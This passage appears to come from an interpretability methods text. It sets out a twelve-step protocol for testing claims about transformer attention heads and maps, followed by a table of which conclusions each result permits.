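Researchers have already used the steps marked "published", or similar ones. Steps marked "argued" follow from the mathematics of attention or from weaknesses in earlier tests, and still need to be tested on real models.

1. State the heads, layers, updated token and predicted word, and whether the claim concerns a map, a head or a token. Decide what result would count against it. (Argued)
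2. Insert the model's own maps and confirm that nothing changes. Check that each ablation affects only the intended head. (Published)
3. Choose heads on one set of texts and test them on another, using log-probability or a difference in logits. (Published)
4. Score head–token pairs and compare the scores with measured effects. (Published for selected word relations, argued for whole maps)
5. Replace each map with its average, then shuffle one head, all heads together, and all heads independently. (Published for average maps and for shuffling whole layers, argued for comparing the two all-head shuffles)
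6. Swap maps between heads in the same layer. (Argued)
7. Search all chosen heads jointly for alternative weights, separate the null-space part, and check whether retrained queries and keys can produce the rest. (Argued, with published methods for some parts)
8. Ablate single heads and groups. Let later layers recompute, then freeze their maps, then freeze all their outputs. (Published as separate procedures)
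9. Compare each effect with those of several hundred random groups from the same layers and with disturbances of equal size. (Published for random groups, argued for equal-sized disturbances of the layer output)
10. Repeat with a second kind of replacement, and check whether the effect depends on abnormal activity in later layers. (Published, but not for attention maps)
11. Report confidence intervals over texts and correct for the number of heads and tests. (Published)
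12. If the claim covers more than one trained model, match the heads and repeat the tests in each. (Published for matching, argued for repeating the tests)

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Scores for head–token pairs predict effects on new texts | The scores rank the pairs correctly for that intervention |
| A shuffle changes the prediction more than equal-sized disturbances do | The prediction depended on where those heads put their weight |
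| The average map changes nothing, but ablating the head does | The prediction needed the head, but not the distinctive features of its map on this text |
| Independent shuffles do more harm than a shared shuffle | The relationship between the heads' maps mattered |
| A map swap changes the prediction | The head-averaged map can't fully explain the prediction |
| The only alternative weights found lie in the null space | The weights aren't unique on this text, which doesn't make the actual weights unfaithful |
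| Ablating one head changes nothing, but ablating a group does | The prediction needed something from the group, but not that head in particular |
| The direct effect is large and the total effect small | The head contributed, and later components made up for its loss |
| The effect is no larger than for random heads | There is no evidence that the chosen heads were special |
| The effect disappears with another replacement or when later activity stays in its normal range | The effect may be an artefact, so it supports no conclusion about the normal computation |
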